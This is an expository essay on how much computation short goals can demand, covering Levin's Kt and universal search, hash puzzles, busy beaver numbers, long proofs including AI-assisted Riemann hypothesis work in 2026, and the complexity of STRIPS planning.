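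Depth measures time and uses length only to decide which programs count. Kt, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised, adds the two together:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂(running time of p), over all programs p that print x,

where l(p) is the length of p in bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. The definition appears, with natural logarithms, in Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984. Unlike K, Kt is computable.

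Kt removes the advantage of exhaustive proof search. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) measures a theorem by the smallest Kt of any of its proofs, given the theorem's statement. Suppose again that the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long. The search program is short, but running through some 2^1000 strings adds about 1,000 bits for time. A program that stores the proof also scores about 1,000. Exhaustive search therefore gives the four-colour theorem a simple proof when we measure by K, but does no better than writing the proof down when we measure by Kt.

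### Universal search

Kt also measures how long Levin's universal search takes to find a solution. The method works on any problem whose solutions are easy to check and requires no other information about the problem. According to *levins great discoveries* (2011), Levin first published the result in 1973 without indicating how the method worked. Levin had run into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends had advised publishing everything quickly, while it was still possible.

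The method runs every possible program at once, giving a program p a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time. Because every program marks its own end, these fractions add up to at most 1. Whenever a program prints something, the search checks whether it is a solution, and stops if it is. Now suppose that some program p prints a solution after t steps, including the check. It receives one step in every 2^l(p), so the whole search ends after at most about

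2^l(p) × t

steps. The logarithm of this is l(p) + log₂ t, the quantity that Kt minimises. The search doesn't have to know which program is best, since the bound holds for every program that works.

The goal affects this formula only through the time needed to check a solution. The burglar's six-digit combination takes about 20 bits to specify, and 2^20 is about a million, which is how many combinations the burglar might have to try. With a twelve-digit lock, the goal is still "open the safe", but the combination takes about 40 bits and the burglar might have to try about a trillion.

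A long goal can require a much shorter search. Suppose the search receives the transcript of the dictated number and has to print the same digits. A solver that copies its input might be 30 bits long, so the search would take about a billion times as long as copying the digits once. Doubling the length of the dictation would double the number of bits in the goal and roughly double the search time, while making the solver ten bits longer would multiply the search time by 1,024.

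This also explains why the bound on K helps so little. It guarantees that a short solver exists, the one that tries everything, but t is enormous for that solver. Ideally, an agent would have a solver that is both short and fast, but a short goal doesn't guarantee one.

Universal search is as fast as any other method up to a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. Byrnes's 50,000-byte training program has 400,000 bits, so finding it by universal search would multiply its running time by about 10^120,412. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin doubts that such constants have to be so large. Every bit the programming language wastes doubles the time, so it is important to use a language that wastes very few. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet they proved Fermat's Last Theorem. This suggests to Levin that they contain some quite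 efficient general method of guessing, though Levin admits that "this is just a feeling".

The human example seems to me to be weak evidence about searching from scratch. Mathematicians can draw on centuries of earlier work, and a solver that is long when written out in full can be short when it builds on what they already know.

Hutter's algorithm avoids the large factor. It searches for proofs that a program computes the required function within a given time limit, and runs the fastest program it has found such a proof for so far. On large inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, provided that the program's time limit is quick to calculate. The algorithm is hardly longer than the specification of the function, so a well-defined problem with a short specification has a short solver with this speed guarantee.

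However, the start-up takes a fixed number of steps that doubles with every bit of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's estimate is more than 10^302 steps, so an agent with one goal to achieve once will never finish the start-up.

### Does a small error in a short goal spread?

Campolo warns that if a short goal and a training algorithm generate an entire policy, we should expect any error in the goal to cause arbitrarily large errors in the policy. The goal then works like a compressed file, and the training algorithm like the program that unpacks it. If the policy is instead a table that lists an action for each situation, an error in one entry changes the agent's action only in that situation.

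Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 100, and at each step it can move left, move right or stay. It should reach square 50 quickly and stay there, so its score at each step is −|x − 50|, where x is its position. The best policy lists an action for each of the 101 squares. Each formula below differs from the correct one by one character.

| Score at each step | Entries of the best policy that change |
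|---|---|
| −2\|x − 50\| | 0 |
| −\|x − 51\| | 2 |
| −\|x − 5\| | 46 |
| \|x − 50\| | 101 |

Campolo is right that a tiny error can change the whole policy. Deleting the minus sign makes the robot move away from the square it should be heading for. This kind of error is always possible, because reversing a goal adds almost nothing to its description. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that a reward function and its negative have comparable complexity when each is paired with a suitably reversed planner. But the other rows show that we shouldn't expect every error to change the whole policy.

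How much an error in a description matters depends partly on the notation. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares getting human values slightly wrong to dialling a telephone number with nine of the ten digits right, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the intended person. Neighbouring telephone numbers belong to unrelated people, whereas squares 50 and 51 are next to each other. Redundancy can also help. Most people would understand "Swtch on the lamp", but readers can't notice a mistake in a description that has no redundancy.

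The number of changed entries is also a poor guide to the damage, since one wrong step can take a robot off a cliff. A better guide is how far the mistaken scores are from the correct ones. Suppose the mistaken utility function V differs from the correct one, U, by at most ε on every outcome. Let v be the best outcome according to V and u the best according to U. Then

U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε,

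so an agent that perfectly optimises the wrong function loses at most 2ε. Writing 51 instead of 50 changes the score by at most 1 per step, so it can cost the robot at most 2 per step, however long the corridor is.

However, the condition has to hold for *every* outcome, so Campolo's concern about large and varied environments has some merit. Two utility functions can agree closely on everything a designer has thought of and disagree wildly on a strange outcome. The more outcomes an agent can reach, the more likely it is that one of them scores very well by the wrong function and badly by the right one. Campolo suggests combining a compact goal with explicit instructions for unusual situations. These instructions would limit some of these errors, but only in situations the designer had foreseen, and they would make the description longer.

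## How much work can a one-line problem demand?

A one-character change can make a goal much harder. Suppose the goal is "find a text whose SHA-256 hash begins with 30 zero bits". SHA-256 is a close relative of SHA512 and scrambles any text into 256 bits that look random. An agent can hash "a1", "a2", "a3" and so on until one works. Each additional zero bit required halves the share of texts that work, so the agent should expect to try about 2^k texts to get k zero bits, although anyone can check the answer by hashing it once.

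| Zero bits required | Expected tries | Time at a billion tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 90 | about 1.2 × 10^27 | 39 billion years |

All three goals have the same number of characters. Adding a zero to the end of k multiplies k by ten, which raises the number of tries to the tenth power. (k can't exceed 256, the length of the hash, but a designer could use a longer hash.) Bitcoin relies on a similar puzzle. Its network adjusts the difficulty so that one of the competing computers succeeds about every ten minutes, and in late 2025 each success took roughly 2^79 tries.

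### One-way functions

The estimate of 2^k assumes that an agent can't do better than guess. We could prove this if SHA-256 were a sealed box that returned truly random bits, because every untried text would have the same chance of working. (A quantum computer would need only about 2^(k/2) tries, and provably not far fewer.) But SHA-256 is a published program, so an agent can study how it works. No published method takes far less work than 2^k tries, but nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

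Cryptographers call a function f "one-way" if it is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time, but when a polynomial-time program, even a randomized one, is given f(x) for a random n-bit x, its chance of finding any input with that output eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every positive k as n grows. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since recovering the primes from their product seems hard for ordinary computers.

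Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can always find out quickly if a problem has a solution, provided that it can check proposed solutions quickly. The answer would have to be no, because if it were yes, we could quickly reverse any easily computed function one bit at a time. Given an output y, we would ask whether some input beginning with 0 produces y. If so, we would keep the 0, and otherwise we would write 1. We would then ask the same about the second bit, with the first bit fixed, and after n questions we would have an n-bit input that produces y.

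Even a "no" would show only that some cases are hard, whereas reversing a one-way function has to be hard for almost every random input. The hash puzzle is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that short goals can require exponential searches. Levin, who devised universal search, also constructed a specific function that is one-way if any function is.

### Why no formula can limit the work

We can estimate how long exhaustive search will take to solve the hash puzzle, but no general formula does the same for all goals. Such a formula, f(n), would give a number of steps within which an agent could achieve every achievable goal of n symbols. No formula that a computer could calculate does this, even if its values are allowed to be absurdly large.

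The proof uses the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop on that input. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When we run D on its own text, it therefore stops if H outputs that it won't, and runs forever if H outputs that it will stop. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

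The goal "press the button once for every step that program p takes before it stops" is only slightly longer to write than p itself. If p stops, an agent with enough time can achieve the goal, but it has to press the button as many times as p takes steps, however clever it is. Suppose we could calculate a limit f(n) on the presses needed for any achievable goal of n symbols. We could then find out whether p stops by counting the goal's symbols, calculating f(n) and running p for that many steps. If p was still running, it would never stop, because otherwise the goal would be achievable and would take more than f(n) presses. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so we can't calculate any such limit.

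In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó found a way to quantify this. A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In Radó's version the symbols are 0 and 1, and a machine with n states follows a table of 2n instructions. Each instruction either stops the machine or specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, so each has 4n + 1 possibilities. The busy beaver number for n states is the largest number of steps that any such machine takes on a blank tape before it stops, ignoring those that never stop.

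| States | Bits needed to specify a machine | Busy beaver number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 22 | 21 |
| 4 | 33 | 107 |
| 5 | 44 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 56 | more than a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of four twos is 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536, and a tower of five already has 19,729 digits. The last entry in the table greatly understates the true value. In 2025 a contributor known as mxdys showed that the six-state number exceeds a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. Going from five states to six adds twelve bits to the description and raises the longest run from 47 million steps to more than that tower.

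The busy beaver numbers eventually outgrow every function that a computer can calculate. If some computable f(n) were always at least as large, we could find out whether any n-state machine ever stops by running it for f(n) steps.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record holder in 1989. A laptop can run it to completion in under a second. But proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping took until 2024, when an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof. The hard part was showing that the machines still running past the record would never stop.

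Changing one number in an equation can make its smallest solution far larger. Suppose the goal is to find positive whole numbers x and y such that x² − 60y² = 1. The smallest solution is x = 31 and y = 4. If we change 60 to 61, the smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. With 62, it is x = 63 and y = 8.

Mathematicians can calculate a limit on the size of the smallest solution for this family, but not for whole-number equations in general. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell for every equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. If we could always compute a limit on the smallest solution, we would have such an algorithm, because we could try every number up to the limit. So for any computable function of an equation's length, there are equations whose smallest solution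 has more digits than the function gives, and an agent would need at least that many steps just to write the solution down.

These theorems concern the worst cases. They show that some short goals take an enormous amount of work, but not whether a particular goal is one of them.

### Short theorems with long proofs

The goal "prove this theorem" has no such limit either, because there is no computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols.

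The argument for this uses a system of axioms in which a computer can check proofs. The system should be strong enough to describe a program's run step by step, and it should never prove that a program stops when it doesn't. If f existed, a computer could find out whether any given statement is a theorem. It would calculate f(n), list every string of symbols up to that length, and check each one. If none was a proof of the statement, no proof would exist.

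Now take the statement "program p stops". If p stops, writing out its run line by line proves the statement. If p never stops, the statement is false and the system doesn't prove it. So the computer could find out whether p stops by checking whether the statement is a theorem. That would again solve the halting problem, so f can't exist.

Within a family of similar theorems, the length of a statement can still help predict the length of its proof. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray, Andronick and colleagues analysed 15,018 lemmas from three large projects that proved properties of software. Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large tended to have a proof four times as long. However, their measure of size also counts the definitions behind a statement, so a one-line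 claim about a complicated program counts as large. The study also covered only working lemmas that people had proved, so it is a poor guide to problems that nobody has solved.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematical statements of similar length can differ enormously in how hard they are to prove. "Every whole number is the sum of four squares" has a proof of about a page, which Joseph-Louis Lagrange found in 1770. "Every odd number above five is the sum of three primes" dates from the same century, but Harald Helfgott was the first to prove it for every such number, in 2013. His proof takes well over a hundred pages and relies on a computer check of all cases up to about 10^30.

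Recent AI results provide many more examples. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

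OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems it tried. The model solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues also note that only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so most of the work went into general proofs rather than searches for a single exception.

The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. But the effort varied a lot. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The result's formal statement is nine lines long, and the paper is 199 pages. OpenAI said this result didn't come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed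 far more than three hours.

The success rate of one in eleven depends on which problems OpenAI chose, so it doesn't measure success on open problems in general. An earlier release is even harder to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. For that release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* compares twelve formal statements with 249 pages of proofs.

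The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many only a sentence long. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The question stayed open for 80 years until May 2026, when, according to noze, an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by finding arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

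Some Erdős problems were instead easy because they had already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers. His site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. Those ten problems could be solved by searching the literature, but no one could have known that from their wording.

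### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that the zeta function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is exactly ½. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and Mathlib is its main library. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib. The formal statement is very short, but it relies on the library's definition of the zeta function.

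The Riemann hypothesis is still fairly short when written out from scratch. Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Scott Aaronson designed a Turing machine with 744 states that stops only if the hypothesis is false. Specifying a machine of that size takes about 17,000 bits, or two kilobytes. Without a proof, a person could watch the machine run for a billion years and still not know whether it would ever stop.

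In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but made progress on a related problem, raising the share of the zeros in question known to have real part ½ from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of itself to check its approaches, while the humans mostly offered encouragement. The mathematician James Maynard said there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to reach the hypothesis itself. Even 100% would not have been a proof, because there could still be rare exceptions among infinitely many zeros.

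On 20 November 2026, Alpöge (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than humans have ever written in that language. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statements of the theorems take up twenty-odd lines.

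The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent proof checkers had accepted it. So we now know that the 744-state machine never stops.

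But the ratio of 17 million lines to twenty is a bad measure of how hard the theorem is. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a proof of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the first. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the shorter proof's theorem statements are identical to the original ones and that it passes the same kinds of checks.

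Most of that excess wasn't unused code. When volunteers deleted everything that the final theorems didn't depend on, they could remove only about 8%, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Sernau's group had to rewrite the proof. Alpöge had expected something like this, and admitted that the original code was full of rubbish, as Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports. (The same article says that Alpöge's widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke.)

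The length of a proof also depends on what the library already contains, just as conditional complexity depends on what information is already given. Jay reports that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds tools that the argument needs, many of which Mathlib lacked. If Mathlib had already included them all, the proof would have needed only the final argument.

### Hard for any method, or hard for the methods of the day

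The button-pressing goals are hard for every agent because the plan is long and no insight can shorten it. Solving an equation whose smallest solution has a trillion digits is hard for the same reason.

No theorem can show that every method needs a long search to prove a particular statement, because if a proof exists, some program prints it immediately. For the Riemann hypothesis, such a program existed in principle in 1859, but nobody knew which one it was. Every method does have to write the proof out, so the length of the shortest proof sets a minimum amount of work. For the Riemann hypothesis, that minimum is at most 76,000 lines of Lean, given Mathlib, and may be far lower.

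The rest of the difficulty depended on what people and machines knew. The hypothesis went from out of reach to proved between August and November 2026, though its wording didn't change. Maynard may well have been right about the approaches Claude tried in August, since the successful proof took a different route. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem. Alpöge recognised a version of that method in one of the arguments in OpenAI's release of 6 October, which is also the date of the first step on Alpöge's timeline.

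We can't tell how much each change contributed. The August attempt began with a one-line request and some encouragement. Claude worked on the November proof with an expert collaborator for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this with OpenAI's single prompts. Alpöge chose the direction and the setting for the decisive step, although Alpöge says Claude was far ahead near the end. All of that guidance added information that wasn't in the one-line goal.

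Forecasters had also misjudged the problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier they still expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky adds that people could reasonably wonder whether AI had previously solved only famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That worry is sensible for a list of 372 successes out of 4,000 attempts. It applies much less to the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named as a test long before any AI system could attempt it.

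The hash puzzle could be either kind of problem. If every method needs close to 2^k tries, 90 zero bits will always be out of reach for a computer that makes a billion tries a second. But SHA-256 may have a pattern that an agent could find by studying it, and the same one-line goal would then take a short calculation.

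## How hard is planning when the goal and the rules are short?

A short goal can be hard to achieve because of something it refers to, such as a hash function or a program that runs for a very long time, or because of the environment. For example, "the lamp is on" can take billions of steps to achieve if there is enough machinery between the agent and the lamp, and a few pages of rules can describe all of that machinery. Researchers in automated planning, the study of programs that find plans, have worked out how hard such problems can get.

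Most of their results use STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 named after an early planning program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. A STRIPS problem lists facts that can be true or false, such as "the door is open" and "the lamp is on", and actions the agent can take. An action's preconditions are the facts that must be true (or must be false) before the agent can take it, and its effects are the facts that it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same. For example, "press the switch" might have the precondition "the robot is at the switch" and the effect "the lamp is on". The problem also specifies whether each fact is true or false at the start, and sets a goal, which specifies this for only some of the facts.

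### Half a trillion steps without a choice

A state assigns true or false to every fact, so n facts describe 2^n states, and 40 facts describe about 1.1 trillion. An action with two preconditions can be written in one line, yet it applies in a quarter of all states, or about 275 billion when there are 40 facts. A planning problem is in effect a compact description of a large graph in which actions connect the states, and a plan is a path through that graph.

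Such a map can contain very long routes. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* builds many of its examples from a binary counter. The facts are like a row of lamps that spell out a binary number, with lamp 1 on the right and all the lamps off at the start. Action i requires lamp i to be off and every lower-numbered lamp to be on. It turns lamp i on and all the lower ones off, which adds 1 to the number. With three lamps, the row goes 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, so lamp 3 comes on at step 4.

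With n lamps, the top lamp comes on at step 2^(n−1). For 40 lamps, the goal "the top lamp is on" takes 2^39 (549,755,813,888) steps. At one step a second, that is about 17,400 years. The rules are 40 actions with 1,640 preconditions and effects in total, which would fit on a few pages. A 41st lamp adds one action and doubles the number of steps.

The plan is hard to carry out only because it is long. In each state only one action is available, the one for the lowest lamp that is off, so "take the only available action" is a complete policy and the agent needs practically no search. The agent can also work out the action at any step from the step number, using the same rule that determines which disc to move in the Tower of Hanoi.

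The top lamp still takes 2^39 steps in a version where every action switches a single lamp, whereas one action in the original can switch 40 at once. This version is based on Gray code, a different way of counting. It has twice as many actions and gives the agent at most two options in any state, one of which leads back to the previous state.

### Turning any goal into a single fact

The counter's goal was already short, but we can make the goal of any STRIPS problem equally short. Suppose the goal lists 25 facts. We add one fact, "done", which starts false, and one action, "finish". The preconditions of "finish" are the 25 goal facts, and its only effect is to make "done" true. The new goal is "done".

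Adding "finish" to the end of any plan for the old goal makes it a plan for the new one. Conversely, every plan for the new goal contains "finish", because no other action makes "done" true. Just before the agent first takes "finish", all 25 of the old goal facts hold and the agent has used only old actions, so those actions form a plan for the old goal. The shortest plan for the new goal is therefore exactly one step longer than the shortest plan for the old one.

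So every STRIPS problem has a near-copy that is just as hard and has a one-fact goal, which means we can't use the length of the goal to tell which STRIPS problems are hard. The 25 facts are now preconditions of the "finish" action, which makes them part of the environment instead of the goal. Similarly, a client could replace a list of 25 requirements with "get the inspector to sign" if the inspector signs only when the building meets all 25. The dictated number could also count as part of either the goal or the environment.

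The starting state can affect a problem's difficulty as much as the rules do. *Algorithms and Limits* describes a family of problems in which the goal is always a single fact and the actions are the same for every problem of a given size. Only the starting state differs, and it encodes a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The agent's first action commits it to showing either that the puzzle has a solution or that it has none. It can show that a solution exists by setting the variables and checking the clauses one by one, but to show that none exists, it has to count through all 2^n settings and point out a violated clause for each.

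With 40 variables, the plan takes fewer than 100,000 steps if the puzzle has a solution and about 2.2 trillion if it has none. A plan that starts with the wrong commitment never reaches the goal. An agent that could always find the first step quickly could therefore quickly tell which of these puzzles have solutions, which would mean that P equals NP.

### What makes planning PSPACE-complete

Complexity classes group problems by how the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with the size of the problem. Each class listed below includes all the ones above it.

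| Class | What solving a problem takes |
|---|---|
| P | polynomial time |
| NP | polynomial time to check a proposed solution |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, with no limit on time |
| EXP | exponential time |
| EXPSPACE | exponential memory |
| 2-EXP | doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n) steps |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP-complete problems take more than polynomial time. Nobody has proved this for PSPACE-complete problems, though almost everyone in the field expects it.

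*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) showed that determining whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough, even though a plan can have half a trillion steps, because the computer doesn't have to write the plan down. To find out whether a route of at most N steps leads from state A to state B, it tries every state as a midpoint and checks whether the midpoint can be reached from A, and B from the midpoint, in at most N/2 steps each. It checks each half in the same way. With 40 facts, it has to halve the distance only 40 times, and storing three states (A, B and the midpoint) for each halving takes about 600 bytes in total. However, the method is very slow, and can require more than 10^490 checks.

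Bylander showed that planning is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE by translating a computer's computations into planning problems. The facts record what is in the computer's memory, and each step the computer can take becomes an action. A plan then exists exactly when the computer would output "yes". So a fast general planner could quickly answer any question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory.

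Bylander then looked for restrictions that would make planning easy, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete when every action is limited to two preconditions and two effects. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, identified which features of the rules make planning hard.

| What the actions can do | Facts listed one by one | Rules with variables |
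|---|---|---|
| Make facts true or false | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Only make facts true, but sometimes require a fact to be false | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Only make facts true, and only require facts to be true | P | EXP-complete |

(NEXP is like NP, but with exponential time for the check.)

A counter works only if actions can make facts false, because the agent has to switch the same lamps on repeatedly. If actions can only make facts true, no action is worth taking twice, so the plan can't be longer than the list of actions. The agent may still go wrong by making a fact true that a later action needs to be false. If no action needs a fact to be false, the agent can take every available action until nothing changes and then check whether it has reached the goal. Even then, finding the *shortest* plan is NP-complete, because one action may help with several parts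 of the goal.

The right-hand column covers rules with variables, such as "move x from y to z". Each rule stands for a separate action for every choice of objects, so the description of the environment can be even shorter. A pattern with six blanks and ten objects to fill them stands for a million facts, each true or false, which gives 2^1,000,000 states. In each row, the variables raise the difficulty by about one exponential. If the rules can also keep creating new objects, as "the number after x" does, then no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Erol and colleagues show that this is true even if every action has only one precondition and can't make anything false.

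### When the length of the goal still matters

The length of the goal does matter under one of Bylander's restrictions, where every action has at most one precondition but can have any number of effects. Planning is still PSPACE-complete if the goal can contain any number of facts, but it takes only polynomial time if that number has a fixed limit.

This is because the agent can work backwards from the goal. If the goal has three facts, the last useful action makes at least one of them true and has at most one precondition, so the agent needs at most three facts to be true before that action. The same holds at every earlier step. With 40 facts in total, the agent has to consider about 82,000 combinations of up to three facts instead of 1.1 trillion states, but working backwards saves nothing if the goal specifies all 40.

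The "finish" action can't shorten the goal here, because it would need a precondition for each goal fact, and each action can have only one. Bylander was surprised to find that limiting the number of goal facts matters only in this case. Once actions can have more preconditions, a single goal fact can expand into many subgoals.

Planning is known to be PSPACE-complete when each action has two preconditions and one effect. With one precondition and one effect, its difficulty was still unknown in February 2026. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS*, explain that this case is at least as hard as any problem in NP and might be harder. They asked how long the shortest plan can be in the worst case, over all choices of actions, start and goal.

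For five facts the answer is 29 steps, and for six it is 39, which took a computer about two weeks to confirm. Visiting every state would take 31 and 63 steps, respectively. In the families of problems that the researchers extended to 16 facts, the longest plan had 176 steps, although there are 65,536 states. This suggests that plans stay fairly short, which would put the problem in NP, but it is weak evidence about large problems. The researchers also asked the language model DeepSeek for a proof, but its answer contained a mistake, which one of their four-fact examples contradicted.

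Every goal in these problems specifies the value of every fact. By Bylander's result, problems with only a few goal facts are easy in this setting, so if any family of these problems is hard, the number of facts in its goals must keep growing.

### An agent that can't see everything

So far the agent has known the start and the exact result of every action, so a fixed sequence of actions has been enough. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, completed an account of how hard planning is without that knowledge. Planning researchers call a plan that chooses later actions according to what the agent observes a conditional plan, and this report calls it a policy.

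| What the agent knows | Deciding whether it can be sure of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| The start and the result of every action | PSPACE-complete |
| Every fact as it goes along, but not an action's result in advance | EXP-complete |
| Nothing it can observe on the way | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Some facts, with uncertain results | 2-EXP-complete |

An agent that can't see the current state has to keep track of all the states it might be in. Five true-or-false facts give 32 states but about 4.3 billion (2^32) sets of states. With 40 facts, writing down the number of possible sets would take more than a trillion binary digits.

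Uncertainty makes planning harder because a plan that is certain to work has to handle every possibility. Similarly, an accountant who knows that an inspector will check one line of an enormous ledger, but not which one, has to get every line right. Rintanen's proof simulates a computer whose memory is far too large to describe with the available facts. The facts describe only one memory cell, and the agent doesn't know which, so a plan that is certain to work must simulate every cell correctly.

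Relaxing the goal can make the problem harder still. If the agent observes nothing and has to reach the goal with a probability of at least 90%, instead of with certainty, no program can determine in every case whether such a plan exists. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this, and related results for agents that collect rewards over an unlimited time, in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003).

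When the goal requires certainty, only the set of possible states matters, and there are finitely many such sets. With a 90% threshold, the exact probabilities matter, and there are infinitely many ways to distribute them. A longer plan might always raise the chance of success slightly, and there is no computable limit on how long a plan we need to consider. Rintanen notes that this holds for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem solvable again, although it can remain very hard. If rewards count for less the later they come, a program can calculate the best achievable total as accurately as we like, because rewards in the distant future hardly affect it, but the program cannot always determine whether the total reaches an exact threshold.

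### Goals about the whole course of events

A STRIPS goal concerns only the final state, but many real goals concern everything that happens. For example, whenever someone presses a lift's call button, the lift must eventually come, and its doors must never open between floors. Engineers write such goals in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The synthesis problem is to find a policy that satisfies the formula whatever the users do, or to show that there is none. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave a method that takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. Every method provably takes that long in the worst case.

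The goal itself can make planning hard, even when the environment is trivial. For example, suppose visitors to an automatic door enter codes n bits long and can choose any code they like. At closing time, one last visitor enters a code, and the door should open only if someone entered the same code earlier in the day. A short formula can express this goal with a few conditions for each bit. But the policy has to store which of the 2^n possible codes have appeared, which takes 2^n bits of memory. That is about a billion bits for 30-bit codes and more than 10^18 for 60-bit codes, although the formula for 60-bit codes is only a few times longer.

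The "finish" action can't express this goal on its own, because it checks only the current state. We would first have to add facts that record the history, and the obvious way to do that takes one fact for every possible code. So the claim that a goal's length doesn't matter holds for goals about the final state, but we can't always build goals about the whole course of events into the environment with so few additions.

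### When a long plan has a short description

Nobody can write out a plan of half a trillion steps, so an agent that needs one has to use a shorter form. The counter's plan has a short form, but most long plans don't. Suppose we add an extra lamp to the 40-lamp counter and give each action two versions, one that leaves the extra lamp on and one that leaves it off. The goal is for the 40 original lamps to be on. Every plan then has 2^40 − 1 steps, with a choice of two versions at each step, so there are 2^(2^40 − 1) plans, and most take about 1.1 trillion bits to describe. The agent can keep its description short by always choosing the version that leaves the extra lamp off.

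Since agents can usually pick a simple plan over a complicated one, it is more important to know whether every solvable problem has at least one plan with a short description. In a sense it does, because "the first plan that exhaustive search finds" describes one, but an agent using that description might wait a very long time to learn even the first action. *Algorithms and Limits* therefore requires descriptions to be quick to use as well as short. One requirement is that the agent can always get the next action quickly. Another is that it can quickly look up any action by its step number, as it can with the counter.

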